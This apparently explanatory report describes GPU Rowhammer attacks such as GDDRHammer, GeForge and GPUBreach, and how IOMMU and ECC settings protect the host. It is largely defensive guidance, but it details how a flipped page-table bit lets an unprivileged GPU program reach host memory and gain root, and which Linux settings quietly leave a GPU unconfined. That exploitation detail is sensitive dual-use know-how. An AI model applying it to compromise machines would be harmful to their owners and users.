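# IOMMU settings and ECC memory as defences against memory-corruption attacks on GPUs and other accelerators

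## How Rowhammer corrupts GPU memory and how a GPU reaches the host

Rowhammer is a fault in memory chips that lets a program change data it has no permission to write. When a program repeatedly opens the same rows of memory cells, cells in nearby rows lose charge and some of their bits flip. For about a decade, researchers knew this mainly as a problem in the memory used by a computer's main processor (the CPU). In 2025 a team produced such flips in the separate memory of a graphics processing unit (GPU). In 2026 several teams used such flips to take over the host, which is the computer that contains the GPU and has its own CPU, memory and operating system.

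The usual advice against these attacks is to turn on two hardware settings, but many machines have one or both off. The IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) translates and checks the addresses devices use to access host memory, which limits how much of the host a hijacked GPU can reach. ECC (error-correcting code) stores extra bits alongside the data so that memory hardware can repair or report flipped bits.

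### Cells, rows and refresh

CPUs and GPUs both keep their working data in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). A DRAM cell stores one bit as electrical charge on a capacitor, and the amount of charge determines whether the bit reads as 0 or 1. Cells are arranged in rows, and rows are grouped into banks. The NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card used in most of the published attacks, has twelve GDDR6 memory chips. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) puts each of the card's banks at roughly 16,000 to 32,000 rows of one or two kilobytes. GDDR6 is common in workstation and consumer cards, while most data-center accelerators use HBM, which stacks memory dies on top of one another.

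To access any byte in a row, the memory controller must first activate the row, which copies the whole row into a buffer. It must close that row before it can open another in the same bank. Cells also leak charge even when idle, so the controller sends a refresh command about every 1.9 microseconds. Each command recharges a batch of rows, and every row is refreshed within 32 milliseconds.

Each activation of a memory row causes electrical interference that makes cells in the adjacent rows leak charge slightly faster. This does no harm if the next refresh comes in time. With enough activations between two refreshes, a weak cell loses so much charge that its bit changes value, and the refresh then restores the wrong value at full strength. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) first described the effect in the academic literature and showed that reading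 one address could corrupt data at others. More than 80% of the memory modules tested were vulnerable.

Ordinary software very rarely triggers this, because caches and the row buffer serve repeated reads without a new activation. An attacker has to get around both. A bank needs about 45 nanoseconds between activations, and Lin, Qu and Saileshwar measured the A6000's actual refresh window at about 22 milliseconds, which leaves time for nearly 500,000 activations before a row's charge is restored. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 16 cards of this model and found that on most of them, the median number of activations needed to flip a vulnerable cell was around 11,000. The refresh window therefore allows more than forty times as many activations as a flip typically needs. Smaller and denser cells flip more easily, and the lowest figure researchers had found in the DDR3 memory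 of 2014 was about 139,000.

### Target Row Refresh

Memory makers responded with Target Row Refresh, a protection inside the memory chip. The chip counts or samples row activations to find the rows that the controller opens unusually often, then refreshes their neighbours ahead of schedule.

A typical tracker follows only about 16 rows per bank, so an attacker who repeatedly accesses more rows than that can keep some of them from being tracked. Researchers did this against CPU memory in 2020 and brought bit flips back on roughly 30% of the DDR4 modules they tested. GDDR6 has a similar mechanism, which its makers do not document. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar evaded it too, but produced only eight bit flips across four banks.

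After an earlier count of eight bit flips, Hu and colleagues averaged 129 per bank on an A6000, and *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reached between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte across four card models, including the A6000. The counts rose because attackers learned to evade the tracker more reliably and to direct more of their activations at the rows that matter, not because the memory got worse. A low flip count on a given card therefore reflects the attack at least as much as the card.

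The one encouraging result is that Hu and colleagues found no flips on A6000-class cards of the newer Ada generation. They suspect that the newer memory has better protection. They may well be right, but the older A6000 also looked fairly resistant until researchers tried harder to induce flips.

### The GPU page table

The effect of a bit flip depends on where it occurs. In the GPUHammer work, a single flip in the weights of image-recognition models cut accuracy by up to 80%. Corrupting weights sabotages data without giving the attacker new rights, but a flip in a page table can grant them.

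Each program on a GPU uses its own range of virtual addresses, which the GPU's hardware translates to physical addresses using a page table. The table is a tree of up to five levels, in which page directories point to lower directories and the last level points to pages of 4 KB, 64 KB or 2 MB. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPUBreach* that NVIDIA cards store the entire tree in GPU memory. It is in the same kind of DRAM as users' data, so it is equally vulnerable to Rowhammer.

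A last-level entry for a small page is 64 bits long. Joel Fernandes, an NVIDIA engineer, spells out the layout for three generations of cards (Turing, Ampere and Ada) in a Linux kernel patch of March 2026, *Add MMU v2 page table types*. NVIDIA's *Pascal MMU Format Changes* gives the meaning of the values. These are the fields that matter here:

| Bits of the entry | Field | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
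| 0 | Valid | The entry is in use |
| 1–2 | Aperture | 0: this GPU's memory; 1: another GPU's memory; 2 or 3: host memory |
| 5 | Privilege | Requests without privilege fail |
| 6 | Read-only | Writes fail |
| 8–32 | Frame number, for GPU memory | Which physical page, in units of 4 KB |
| 8–53 | Frame number, for host memory | The same, with room for larger addresses |

The aperture field specifies whether a page is in the card's memory or the host's. Entries that point to the host are normal, since GPU programs routinely use data stored there. The separation between card and host therefore depends on a few stored bits, as do the rules about who may write where.

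Suppose an entry maps a page that starts 64 MB into GPU memory. Frame numbers count in steps of 4 KB, so the frame number is 64 MB ÷ 4 KB = 16,384. The frame number field starts at bit 8, so bit 20 of the entry is bit 12 of the frame number, which represents 2¹² = 4,096. That bit is 0 in 16,384. Flipping it to 1 changes the frame number to 20,480, which is the page at 80 MB. The program still uses the same virtual address, and the entry is still valid but now points to memory 16 MB further on.

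The same calculation works for every bit of the frame number. If *n* is the bit's position in the whole entry (8 to 32 for GPU memory), a flip moves the mapping by 2ⁿ⁺⁴ bytes, upward if the bit was 0 and downward if it was 1. In the GPUBreach experiments, Lin and colleagues found nine flips they could use. Three were at bit 20, and the one at bit 31 moved a mapping the farthest, by 32 GB.

Most bit flips can't be used to attack page tables. Some miss the frame number, and others change the address too little. In a table of 2 MB pages, for example, a flip at bit 16 shifts the address by 1 MB, which is still inside the same page. The nine usable flips came out of 34, and Hu and colleagues could use 9.2% of theirs. Raw flip counts therefore overstate the danger to page tables by a factor of roughly four to ten, though an attack needs only one usable flip.

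### From the card to the host

GPUs constantly use host memory to fetch input, return results and exchange messages with their driver, the part of the operating system that runs the device. They use direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes host memory without the CPU handling each transfer. Miller, Henderson and Jelinek's *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide* describes how this works on Linux. The driver sets up a buffer in host memory, the kernel works out an address by which the device can reach that buffer, and the driver passes the address to the device. DMA bypasses the CPU's page tables, which keep ordinary programs out of each other's memory. On simple systems the device uses physical addresses, while on others an IOMMU translates the device's addresses into physical ones.

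NVIDIA's kernel driver also builds the GPU page tables. When a program requests memory through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU software, the driver chooses the pages and writes the page-table entries, which the program cannot write itself. The driver runs with the full privileges of the operating system kernel. Access rights are decided only when the driver writes an entry. After that, the translation hardware uses whatever the entry contains and cannot distinguish an entry with a flipped bit from any other.

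A memory fault can breach access rights by corrupting the tables that map a program's memory. In GDDRHammer and GPUBreach, the bit flip changed only a frame number, but this redirected one of the attacking program's mappings to a page that held part of the program's own page table. The program could then change those page-table entries with ordinary writes and needed no more flips. *GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, achieved the same result by corrupting a page directory, which is one level higher in the page-table hierarchy.

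A program in that position can point an entry at any page of GPU memory, including other users' data. It can also set the aperture to host memory, and then its reads and writes leave the card as DMA. NVIDIA's document gives 47 bits for host addresses, enough for 128 TB, so the entry format imposes no useful limit. With no IOMMU restricting the card, Hu and colleagues could read and write all of the host's memory. That memory holds the kernel and its records of what each process may do, so this access amounts to full control of the machine. Going from an ordinary program's rights to root is called privilege escalation. GeForge ended with a root shell on a host with an RTX 3060, a consumer card, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

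In an earlier attack on CPUs, Seaborn and Dullien (2015), writing for Google's Project Zero, used bit flips in page tables to gain kernel privileges. The corrupted table and the kernel were in the same memory, whereas an attack from a GPU must first flip a bit on the card and then cross to the host. ECC defends against the first step and the IOMMU against the second, so neither can replace the other.

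### Who the attacker is

The papers assume much the same attacker, an ordinary program that is allowed to run code on the GPU but has no administrator rights. The attacks don't require physical access to the machine. Hu and colleagues also assume that the program can run code on the CPU, as nearly any GPU program does, and that the operating system is fully up to date.

An attacker can run such a program as a customer on a shared GPU. Cloud providers and computing clusters let several customers take turns on one GPU, or run on it at the same time from separate containers. GPUBreach does not cover cards that an operator has divided into virtual GPUs or hardware partitions.

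These attacks are also possible on a GPU that is not shared. On a single-user workstation with no untrusted tenants, the attacker can be any program the user starts. There may be no other customer's data on the card to steal, but the page tables in GPU memory and the kernel in host memory are still targets.

The attacker needs time on the particular card, because weak cells differ from one card to the next. In GPUBreach, finding each usable bit flip took about three hours of hammering. The takeover of GPU memory that followed took less than 20 seconds, and Hu and colleagues averaged 63 seconds from the start of their attack to reaching the host's memory. A defender therefore has hours to detect the search for flips, but almost no time to detect the takeover once it begins.

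In the older kind of DMA attack, someone plugs in a malicious device. Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection* describes a typical case in which the owner takes a break and an attacker connects a device to a Thunderbolt or USB4 port, then leaves with the machine's secrets a few minutes later. In *Thunderclap*, Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues suggested that seconds of physical access could be enough. Windows counters such attacks by using the IOMMU to block external devices whose drivers do not support memory isolation, at least until an authorized user has signed in. In a Rowhammer attack, the hostile DMA comes instead from the machine's own graphics card, which the owner installed and which runs the vendor's genuine driver. Locking the room or disabling external ports therefore does not prevent the attack.

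### Timeline

GPUHammer came out in July 2025. Three more attacks became public together in April 2026 (*new rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running nvidia gpus*, 2026). NVIDIA had known of GPUBreach since 11 November 2025. It learned of GPUThor on 29 April 2026 and asked the researchers to delay their paper until 25 August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Kim and colleagues describe Rowhammer in CPU memory |
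| July 2025 | GPUHammer: Lin and colleagues flip bits on a GPU card and spoil the output of AI models |
| April 2026 | GDDRHammer: Hu and colleagues reach all host memory from the GPU, with the IOMMU off |
| April 2026 | GeForge: Wan and colleagues gain root on the host, with the IOMMU off |
| April 2026 | GPUBreach: Lin and colleagues gain root with the IOMMU on and ECC off |
| August 2026 | GPUThor: Lin and colleagues show privilege escalation with ECC on |

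## What an IOMMU checks and which attacks it stops

For each DMA request, the IOMMU checks whether the host's kernel has given the device access to the page at the requested address. If it has, the IOMMU replaces the address with a physical one and lets the request through. If not, it blocks the request. Most desktop and server processors include an IOMMU. Intel's is called VT-d, AMD's is AMD-Vi, and Arm's is the SMMU.

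### Three units that translate addresses

A computer with a graphics card has three kinds of address-translation hardware. The CPU and the GPU each have a memory management unit (MMU), which translates the virtual addresses used by programs running on that processor. The IOMMU translates the addresses that devices send to the host.

| Unit | Accesses it translates | Where its tables are | What writes the tables |
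|---|---|---|---|
| CPU's MMU | Those of programs on the CPU | Host memory | The host's kernel |
| GPU's MMU | Those of programs on the GPU | GPU memory | The GPU driver |
| IOMMU | DMA from devices | Host memory | The host's kernel |

When a GPU program uses host memory, two units translate the address in its request. The GPU's MMU first looks up the program's virtual address in the GPU page table. If the entry's aperture field specifies host memory, the request leaves the card with the address from that entry, and the IOMMU translates that address again. Lin and colleagues explain in GPUBreach that when the IOMMU is on, the frame number in such an entry refers to an I/O virtual address (IOVA), which the device uses for host memory and the IOMMU translates.

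The published attacks flip bits only in GPU memory, so they leave the IOMMU's tables untouched.

### One access, step by step

When a GPU program reads from a buffer in host memory, the card sends a read request over PCI Express, which connects it to the host. The request carries the address and a 16-bit requester ID, which identifies the sender by bus (8 bits), device (5 bits) and function (3 bits). One card can contain several functions, such as graphics and audio. The host assigns the bus numbers, and the card's bus hardware adds the ID to each request. Because the ID doesn't come from the GPU page table, a program that rewrites its page-table entries can change the address it sends but can't make the request appear to come from another device, such as the network card.

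The IOMMU uses the requester ID to find the device's record in a table in host memory, and that record points to the device's page tables. Two devices can therefore send the same address and reach different memory, or the IOMMU can allow one request and block the other.

Like the GPU page table, these page tables form a tree. In a common format, an IOVA has 48 bits. The lowest 12 bits give the position within a 4 KB page. The other 36 form four groups of 9, and each group selects one of 512 entries at one level of the tree. An entry at the top level covers 512 GB of addresses, and entries at the levels below cover 1 GB, 2 MB and 4 KB.

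The last entry also has separate permission bits for reading and writing. If the card only needs to read a buffer, the kernel can leave the write bit off. Any write the card makes to that buffer then fails, even though the address has a valid translation.

If the entry exists and permits the access, the IOMMU replaces the upper 36 bits with the physical page number, keeps the lower 12 and passes the request on. It also caches the translation, so the next access to the same page doesn't need another walk through the tables.

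If the entry is missing or forbids the access, the IOMMU raises a fault. It discards a write or returns an error instead of data for a read. It also records the device, the address and the reason, which Linux prints in the kernel log. A CPU page fault is often routine because the kernel can load the missing page and let the program continue, but a DMA fault usually ends the access for good. A working driver should rarely cause a DMA fault, so any logged for the graphics card are worth an alert.

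### The same GPU entry with the IOMMU off and on

Suppose an attacker's program has gained control of its own GPU page table, as in the published attacks, and the attacker wants to read kernel data at 5 GB in the host's physical memory. The program changes one entry, setting the aperture to host memory and the frame number to 5 GB ÷ 4 KB = 1,310,720. When the program uses that entry, the card sends a request for address 5 GB.

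With the IOMMU off, the memory controller treats 5 GB as a physical address. No hardware checks whether the card should have access to it, so the controller returns the kernel's data. A write would also succeed.

With the IOMMU on, the address 5 GB is an IOVA. In this example, the driver has set up only one buffer for the card, 2 MB long and starting at IOVA 3 GB, which the kernel has placed at 9 GB in physical memory. The IOMMU finds the card's page tables and follows entry 0 at the top level. Each entry at the next level covers 1 GB, so 5 GB selects entry 5. That entry is empty, so the access faults.

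The program could try 3 GB instead, which needs a frame number of 786,432. That access would succeed, but it would reach the driver's buffer at 9 GB.

| Frame number in the GPU entry | Address the card sends | Memory reached with the IOMMU off | Memory reached with the IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,310,720 | 5 GB | Physical address 5 GB (kernel data) | None: the access faults |
| 786,432 | 3 GB | Physical address 3 GB | Physical address 9 GB (the driver's buffer) |

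With the IOMMU on, the program cannot reach physical address 5 GB, whatever frame number it uses. Reaching it would require an entry containing that address in the card's IOMMU tables, and only the kernel writes those entries. This assumes the IOMMU translates the card's addresses. In passthrough mode it does not, so the outcome is the same as with the IOMMU off.

### GDDRHammer and GeForge

Two of the attacks published in April 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, reached host memory this way. GDDRHammer comes from seven researchers at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Georgia Tech. GeForge comes from six at Clemson, Purdue, the University of Rochester, the University of Western Australia and the company HydroX AI.

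| | GDDRHammer | GeForge |
|---|---|---|
| Cards with bit flips | RTX A6000 (16 of 17 tested) | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 |
| Flip counts | 7 to 123 per card in six hours | Over 1,100 on the RTX 3060, 202 on the RTX A6000 |
| Corrupted entry | One that maps a 2 MB page | One that points to a lower page table |
| Access gained | All GPU and host memory | All GPU and host memory, then a root shell |
| IOMMU | Off | Off |

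Hu and colleagues projected rates of 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte for the 16 vulnerable A6000s, averaging 1,032, from small samples. Their hourly figures work out to 7 flips in six hours on the least vulnerable card and 123 on the most vulnerable, which implies that they hammered only about 30 MB on each.

The average card produced about 28 flips in six hours. Since 9.2% of the team's flips were usable against page tables, an attacker could expect two or three usable flips in that time, which is close to the rate of one every three hours in GPUBreach. The least vulnerable card might yield none in six hours.

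Press reports disagree about which card GeForge caused 202 flips on. The report that Schneier on Security quotes gives 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an "RTX 6000". Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* gives 202 for an RTX A6000. The difference matters because "RTX 6000" could also mean the newer RTX 6000 Ada, and Hu and colleagues found no flips on any of the eight Ada cards they tested.

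The card was almost certainly the older A6000. Wan and colleagues list an RTX A6000 with 48 GB of memory as their second test card, and in GPUThor, Lin and colleagues list the same model for GeForge. The press report *new rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running nvidia gpus* also places both attacked cards in NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the A6000 but not the Ada card. The two are easy to confuse because Hu and colleagues label the newer card "Ada RTX A6000" in one of their tables. GeForge is therefore not evidence that the Ada card is vulnerable.

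#### Which part of the page table each attack corrupted

According to *GPU Memory Exploits*, the joint website of the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams, GDDRHammer corrupts the GPU's last-level page table, and GeForge corrupts the directory just above it, called PD0.

GDDRHammer and GeForge both flip a bit in a PD0 entry. GDDRHammer attacks mappings of 2 MB pages, NVIDIA's default. Hu and colleagues explain that for pages of this size the page-table tree ends one level early, so PD0 is the last-level table. The entry that GDDRHammer changes therefore maps a page of data. In GeForge, the entry points to a lower page table, and the flip redirects it to a forged one, as Wan and colleagues show in their slides.

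The difference could matter to a defence inside the GPU, such as one that protects only certain levels of the tree, but not to the IOMMU, which handles only requests that leave the card for host memory.

#### The access gained

To test GDDRHammer, Hu and colleagues ran a separate process on the CPU that kept a secret in host memory. The attacking program read and overwrote the secret, and the team confirmed that it could do the same everywhere else in GPU and host memory. The victim process made the attack easier by printing the secret's address. A real attacker would have to search for a target, but since they could read all of host memory, this would mainly delay the attack.

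GDDRHammer demonstrated its attack on only one card model, with memory from one manufacturer, and reviewers raised this as a concern. GeForge's success on the RTX 3060 partly addresses it.

#### How strong the evidence is that the IOMMU stops them

Wan and colleagues mark GeForge's access to host memory as possible "Without IOMMU", and the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams write that the attack reaches host memory when the IOMMU is disabled.

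The evidence for GDDRHammer is less direct. Hu and colleagues say that they attacked a default configuration with 2 MB pages and ECC off, but they don't give the IOMMU setting and say only that stricter isolation in the driver and the IOMMU "may help". In the GPUThor paper, Lin and colleagues state that the IOMMU was disabled in both attacks. Press coverage of the April papers also lists a disabled IOMMU as a requirement.

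Hu and colleagues don't report a test in which the IOMMU stopped GDDRHammer. The conclusion that it would rests on how the IOMMU works, and the best experimental support comes from GPUBreach. In that attack, Lin and colleagues had the same control over GPU page tables on a machine with the IOMMU on, but the card could reach only the host memory that the IOMMU permitted. They couldn't read and write the kernel's data directly and had to find another way in. This is good evidence that an IOMMU that translates the card's addresses blocks the direct route used in GDDRHammer and GeForge.

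The IOMMU does not stop the steps of an attack that happen on the card. Flipping bits in GPU memory and accessing other users' data there involve no DMA to the host, so the IOMMU has nothing to check. On a shared GPU, an attacker could still read or change another customer's data with the IOMMU on.

### The argument for relying on the IOMMU

The argument that an IOMMU protects the host from a hijacked GPU has three premises:

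1. Every GPU access to host memory passes through the IOMMU.
2. The IOMMU's tables are out of the GPU's reach.
3. The memory that the IOMMU lets the GPU access is harmless, meaning that nothing the GPU does there can give an attacker control of the host.

If all three are true, an attacker can't use DMA from the GPU to take over the host.

#### Does every access pass through the IOMMU?

An ordinary graphics card connects to the host through PCI Express. Its requests for host memory arrive at the processor, where the IOMMU checks them before they reach the memory controller. A GPU program has no path to host memory that avoids this check. Rewriting the GPU page table can change the address the card sends, but the request still goes through the IOMMU.

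An optional PCI Express feature called Address Translation Services lets a device get translations from the IOMMU in advance and cache them. The device then marks later requests as already translated, and the IOMMU normally lets these through without looking up the address again. This speeds up DMA but relies on the device to apply the mark correctly. A purpose-built malicious device could mark requests for any address as already translated.

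A hijacked GPU is different because its bus hardware and firmware are still genuine, so an attacker who controls only its page tables probably can't forge the mark. However, this hasn't been tested in any of the GPU attacks discussed here. If the card doesn't need the feature, leaving it off avoids the risk.

Traffic between devices is another gap. GPU page-table entries can also point to another GPU's memory, and depending on how the machine is wired and configured, requests between the cards may go through a switch or a direct link without passing the IOMMU. That could put data on the second card at risk, but it does not by itself give access to host memory.

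For host memory, then, the premise holds on a machine where the IOMMU translates the GPU's addresses and the card doesn't use pre-translated requests.

#### Are the IOMMU's tables out of reach?

The IOMMU's tables are in ordinary host memory, but the GPU cannot overwrite them by DMA unless the kernel maps them for the card, which it has no reason to do. Without that mapping, the IOMMU would look up the GPU's request in those same tables, find no entry for the pages that contain them, and the request would fault.

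A program can legitimately cause new entries to be added to the IOMMU's tables. When it uses CUDA to share some of its own host memory with the GPU, the driver has the kernel map those pages for the card. But the kernel and driver decide which physical pages go into the entries, so the program gains access only to memory it could already use, not to the kernel's pages or another user's.

An attacker might instead try to corrupt the tables with Rowhammer. They would have to hammer the host's memory rather than the GPU's, because the electrical interference affects only nearby rows in the same memory chip. This isn't impossible, since the threat model in GDDRHammer allows the attacker to run programs on the CPU. But an attacker who can flip chosen bits in host memory could attack the CPU's page tables directly, as Seaborn and Dullien did in 2015, and wouldn't need the GPU.

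An attacker may also be able to hammer host memory with DMA. In their review of earlier work, Lin and colleagues mention Throwhammer, an attack that caused bit flips over a network. In principle, a hijacked GPU could repeatedly access the buffers it is allowed to use and disturb nearby memory rows. None of the GPU takeovers in this report's timeline used this method.

The premise therefore holds against the published GPU attacks, but it depends on the host's own memory resisting Rowhammer, which turning on the IOMMU does not ensure.

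#### Is the permitted memory harmless?

The driver can't work without sharing some host memory with the card, so the IOMMU has to let the card access it. This memory includes messages that the driver reads while running with full kernel privileges. GPUBreach gained root with the IOMMU on by tampering with this shared memory, using only accesses that the IOMMU is supposed to allow.

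## What it means for an IOMMU to be enabled

Firmware settings can show the IOMMU as enabled while the graphics card can still read and write all of the host's memory. "Enabled" can refer to several separate conditions, and an IOMMU confines a hijacked GPU only if all of them are met. In its August 2026 guidance on GPUThor, NVIDIA therefore tells owners to turn on the IOMMU and verify it. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for US research, asked its sites to check that their IOMMUs were "actively enforcing DMA isolation".

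| What has to be true | What decides it | What a compromised GPU can reach otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The machine has an IOMMU | Processor and motherboard | All host memory |
| The firmware turns it on and describes it to the operating system | Firmware settings | All host memory |
| The kernel uses it | Kernel build and boot options | All host memory |
| The kernel has put the GPU in a translated domain | Kernel default, or a setting for that device | All host memory |
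| The kernel removes old mappings at once | Kernel default or boot option | Some recently released pages, for a few milliseconds |

A domain is a set of IOMMU page tables that the kernel attaches to one or more devices. Even if every condition listed in the table is met, the GPU can still access the buffers its driver shares with it, and that access was enough for the GPUBreach attack.

### Firmware and kernel

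Missing hardware is the least likely problem. The firmware switch for the IOMMU is usually labelled VT-d on Intel boards and AMD-Vi or IOMMU on AMD boards. Intel boards often have a separate switch, "Intel Virtualization Technology", for VT-x, the processor feature that runs virtual machines, so a machine can run virtual machines with VT-d off.

The firmware also has to report the IOMMU to the operating system, through tables that it leaves in memory at startup. The Linux kernel documentation's *x86 IOMMU Support* introduces these tables, which are called DMAR on Intel machines and IVRS on AMD machines. If the table is missing, the kernel starts as if the machine had no IOMMU.

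Dolphin Interconnect Solutions' *Enabling and Disabling IOMMU / VT-d* states that the IOMMU is active only if both the firmware and the kernel enable it. On Linux, the boot option `intel_iommu=on` enables Intel's IOMMU driver and `intel_iommu=off` disables it. If neither is set, the default depends on how the distribution built its kernel. AMD's driver starts unless the administrator adds `amd_iommu=off`.

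Two other options in the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel parameters* are easy to misread. `iommu=soft`, which sounds like a software IOMMU, makes the kernel copy data through buffers that a device can address, and it can keep the kernel from using the real IOMMU. The device can still send any address. `intel_iommu=igfx_off` leaves the IOMMU running but exempts a graphics device that has its own IOMMU unit, so that device uses physical addresses again.

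### Passthrough mode

In passthrough mode the IOMMU is running, but the kernel lets a device's addresses through untranslated. Administrators often enable this mode for reasons unrelated to the GPU. In a tuning guide for its 700 series network cards, for example, Intel (2024) recommends adding `iommu=pt` to the boot options when VT-d is on in the firmware. This removes the overhead of translating addresses for the host's own network traffic, while virtual machines keep the benefits of VT-d.

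Suppose an administrator follows that advice on a server that also contains an RTX A6000. The option sets the default for the whole machine, so the graphics card goes into passthrough mode along with the network card. The firmware still shows VT-d as enabled, and Linux still lists a working IOMMU. But if a program has taken over the GPU page table and makes the card request address 5 GB, the request reaches physical address 5 GB, as it would with no IOMMU. None of the published GPU attack papers reports testing passthrough mode separately, but this result follows from how the mode works.

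Linux Kernel Driver DataBase's *CONFIG_IOMMU_DEFAULT_PASSTHROUGH* describes a build option that makes passthrough the default for "trusted devices", which get "unrestricted access to memory". Linux bases this trust on where the device is attached. It can treat a device on an external Thunderbolt port as untrusted and translate its addresses even when passthrough is the default, but it normally trusts an internal graphics card, whatever program is running on it.

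A distribution can make passthrough the default in its kernel, so the absence of `iommu=pt` from the boot options doesn't prove that the kernel translates the GPU's addresses. An administrator can request translation explicitly with `iommu=nopt`. The kernel's list of boot options long included `pt` and `nopt` without explanation. Dunlap (2026), in *[PATCH] iommu* explains that they are equivalent to `iommu.passthrough=1` and `iommu.passthrough=0`.

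"GPU passthrough" means giving a virtual machine direct use of a card, which is different from running the IOMMU in passthrough mode. Lenovo Press' *An Introduction to IOMMU Infrastructure in the Linux Kernel* also calls this model pass-through. With GPU passthrough, the IOMMU normally translates the card's addresses, which confines the card to the virtual machine's memory. A server can therefore run in passthrough mode for its own devices and still translate addresses for a card assigned to a virtual machine.

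### Strict and deferred removal of mappings

When a driver no longer needs a buffer, the kernel deletes the buffer's entry from the IOMMU's page tables. But the IOMMU may still have the old translation in its cache, and will keep using it until the kernel clears it. In strict mode, the kernel clears the cached translation before it releases the address. In deferred mode, also called lazy mode, the kernel waits and clears many cached translations together, which takes less time.

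For example, the IOMMU might translate a driver buffer's address, IOVA 3 GB, to physical address 9 GB. Suppose the driver then releases the buffer and the kernel gives that physical memory to another program. In strict mode, a later GPU access to IOVA 3 GB faults. In deferred mode, the access may still reach physical address 9 GB and read or overwrite the other program's data.

The Linux kernel defaults to deferred mode if it is built with the Intel or AMD IOMMU driver, and to strict mode otherwise. Most PCs and servers that use IOMMU translation therefore run in deferred mode. On these machines, Linux normally clears old translations within about 10 milliseconds, or sooner if its queue fills.

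An attacker could do damage in the ten milliseconds that a leftover translation can last. In GPUThor, once Lin and colleagues controlled the GPU page table on a machine with the IOMMU off, they gained root on the host in under 1 millisecond. But they could write anywhere in host memory, whereas a leftover translation gives access only to a page that the driver has just given up. An attacker would need the kernel to reuse that page for something valuable within those ten milliseconds. None of the published GPU attacks relied on this, and moving a GPU out of passthrough mode matters far more than moving it from deferred to strict mode.

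The option `iommu.strict=1` enables strict mode. Older guides give the equivalent options `intel_iommu=strict` or `amd_iommu=fullflush`, which Garry marked as deprecated in *iommu*. Murphy (2021), in *[PATCH] iommu*, notes that on x86 machines an explicit request for strict mode by either method takes precedence.

### Traffic between devices

Requests from one card to another can bypass the IOMMU if the two share a PCI Express switch. Each card makes some of its registers or memory available at a range of addresses, and the switch may send a request for an address in another card's range directly to that card.

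Access Control Services (ACS) is a PCI Express feature that makes a switch send requests between its devices up towards the processor, where the IOMMU can check them. Without ACS, a compromised GPU could bypass the IOMMU and reach another GPU's memory or, for example, a network card's control registers. An attacker who can write to those registers might be able to make the network card perform DMA with the card's own permissions.

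Linux accounts for these paths by sorting devices into IOMMU groups. A group is the smallest set of devices that the IOMMU can isolate from the rest of the machine. A graphics card's display and audio functions often form one group, and cards behind a switch without ACS usually share a group too. The kernel gives each group a single default domain, so a compromised GPU can also use any mapping the kernel has made for other devices in its group. Ideally, the group contains only the card's own functions.

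Separate IOMMU groups do not prove that devices are isolated. Linux forms the groups when it detects the devices and does not change them if ACS is turned off later, which some operators of multi-GPU servers do with scripts to speed up traffic between cards. An unofficial kernel patch, which hobbyists use to assign graphics cards to virtual machines, also makes Linux treat ACS as present where it isn't, so it can put devices that aren't isolated in separate groups.

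Some accelerators exchange data over links that bypass PCI Express. AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)* explains that its Instinct accelerators use XGMI links for DMA between one another. ACS has no effect on these links, and the host's IOMMU does not check one accelerator's accesses to another's memory over them.

With Address Translation Services (ATS), the device caches address translations, so when the kernel removes a mapping, it also has to rely on the device to discard its cached copy when requested. A device that failed to do so could keep using the old address. An attacker who controls only the GPU page table probably can't cause that failure.

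Linux doesn't use ATS for devices it considers untrusted, but it doesn't consider an internal GPU untrusted. The boot option `pci=noats` turns ATS off for the whole machine. Some accelerators need ATS to share a program's memory with the CPU, so administrators should test their software with this option before relying on it.

### Before the operating system starts

The IOMMU restricts nothing at power-on. The firmware must set it up for the early part of the boot, and the operating system later sets it up again with its own tables. Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection (Memory Access Protection) for OEMs* lists what manufacturers must do in between. The firmware must isolate the buffers of every device capable of DMA until it hands over control, then return the IOMMU to its power-on state. To protect memory from then until Windows loads its drivers, the firmware must also block DMA from PCI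 Express ports whose devices don't need it yet.

If DMA protection is off or reduced, the firmware must record "DMA Protection Disabled" in a log that the machine's security chip, the TPM, protects against tampering. This record is useful only if the firmware identifies the state correctly. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (December 2025) described boards whose firmware reported that DMA protection was active but had failed to set up the IOMMU for early boot.

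Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of Riot Games found the flaw while looking for cheats. Some players cheat by installing a DMA card that reads or changes a game's memory. Al-Sharifi explains that the setting appeared to be on, but the IOMMU was not fully working in the first seconds after power-on. A card could inject code during that time, so the operating system could not verify that it had started in a clean state.

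The CERT notice lists boards from ASRock, ASUS, GIGABYTE and MSI as affected. It lists six other companies, including Intel, AMD and Supermicro, as unaffected, and the remaining 14 entries, including Dell, HP and Lenovo, as unknown. Boards with AMD processors may still be affected, because the fault was in the board makers' firmware and GIGABYTE's updates cover AMD chipsets too. Owners of ASUS boards need to both install the update and set IOMMU DMA Protection to "Enable with Full Protection".

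This flaw doesn't help an attacker carry out the published Rowhammer attacks. It requires a malicious device that is active during startup, which is why the CERT Coordination Center describes the attacker as physically present. A Rowhammer attacker's program can't run until the operating system has started, and by then the kernel may already have set up the IOMMU itself. The driver also builds new GPU page tables after a reboot, which removes any corrupted entries. The flaw matters here mainly because it shows that a firmware status message can be wrong.

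### Checking the setting on Linux

The state Linux reports for each device is much better evidence than the firmware screen. The directory `/sys/class/iommu/` is empty if the kernel isn't using an IOMMU. If it has entries, such as `dmar0` on an Intel machine, the IOMMU is running. But the directory looks the same in passthrough mode, so this check alone wouldn't reveal the problem on the server with the tuned network card.

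The more useful check is the GPU's own group:

1. Find the card's PCI address with `lspci`, for example `0000:65:00.0`.
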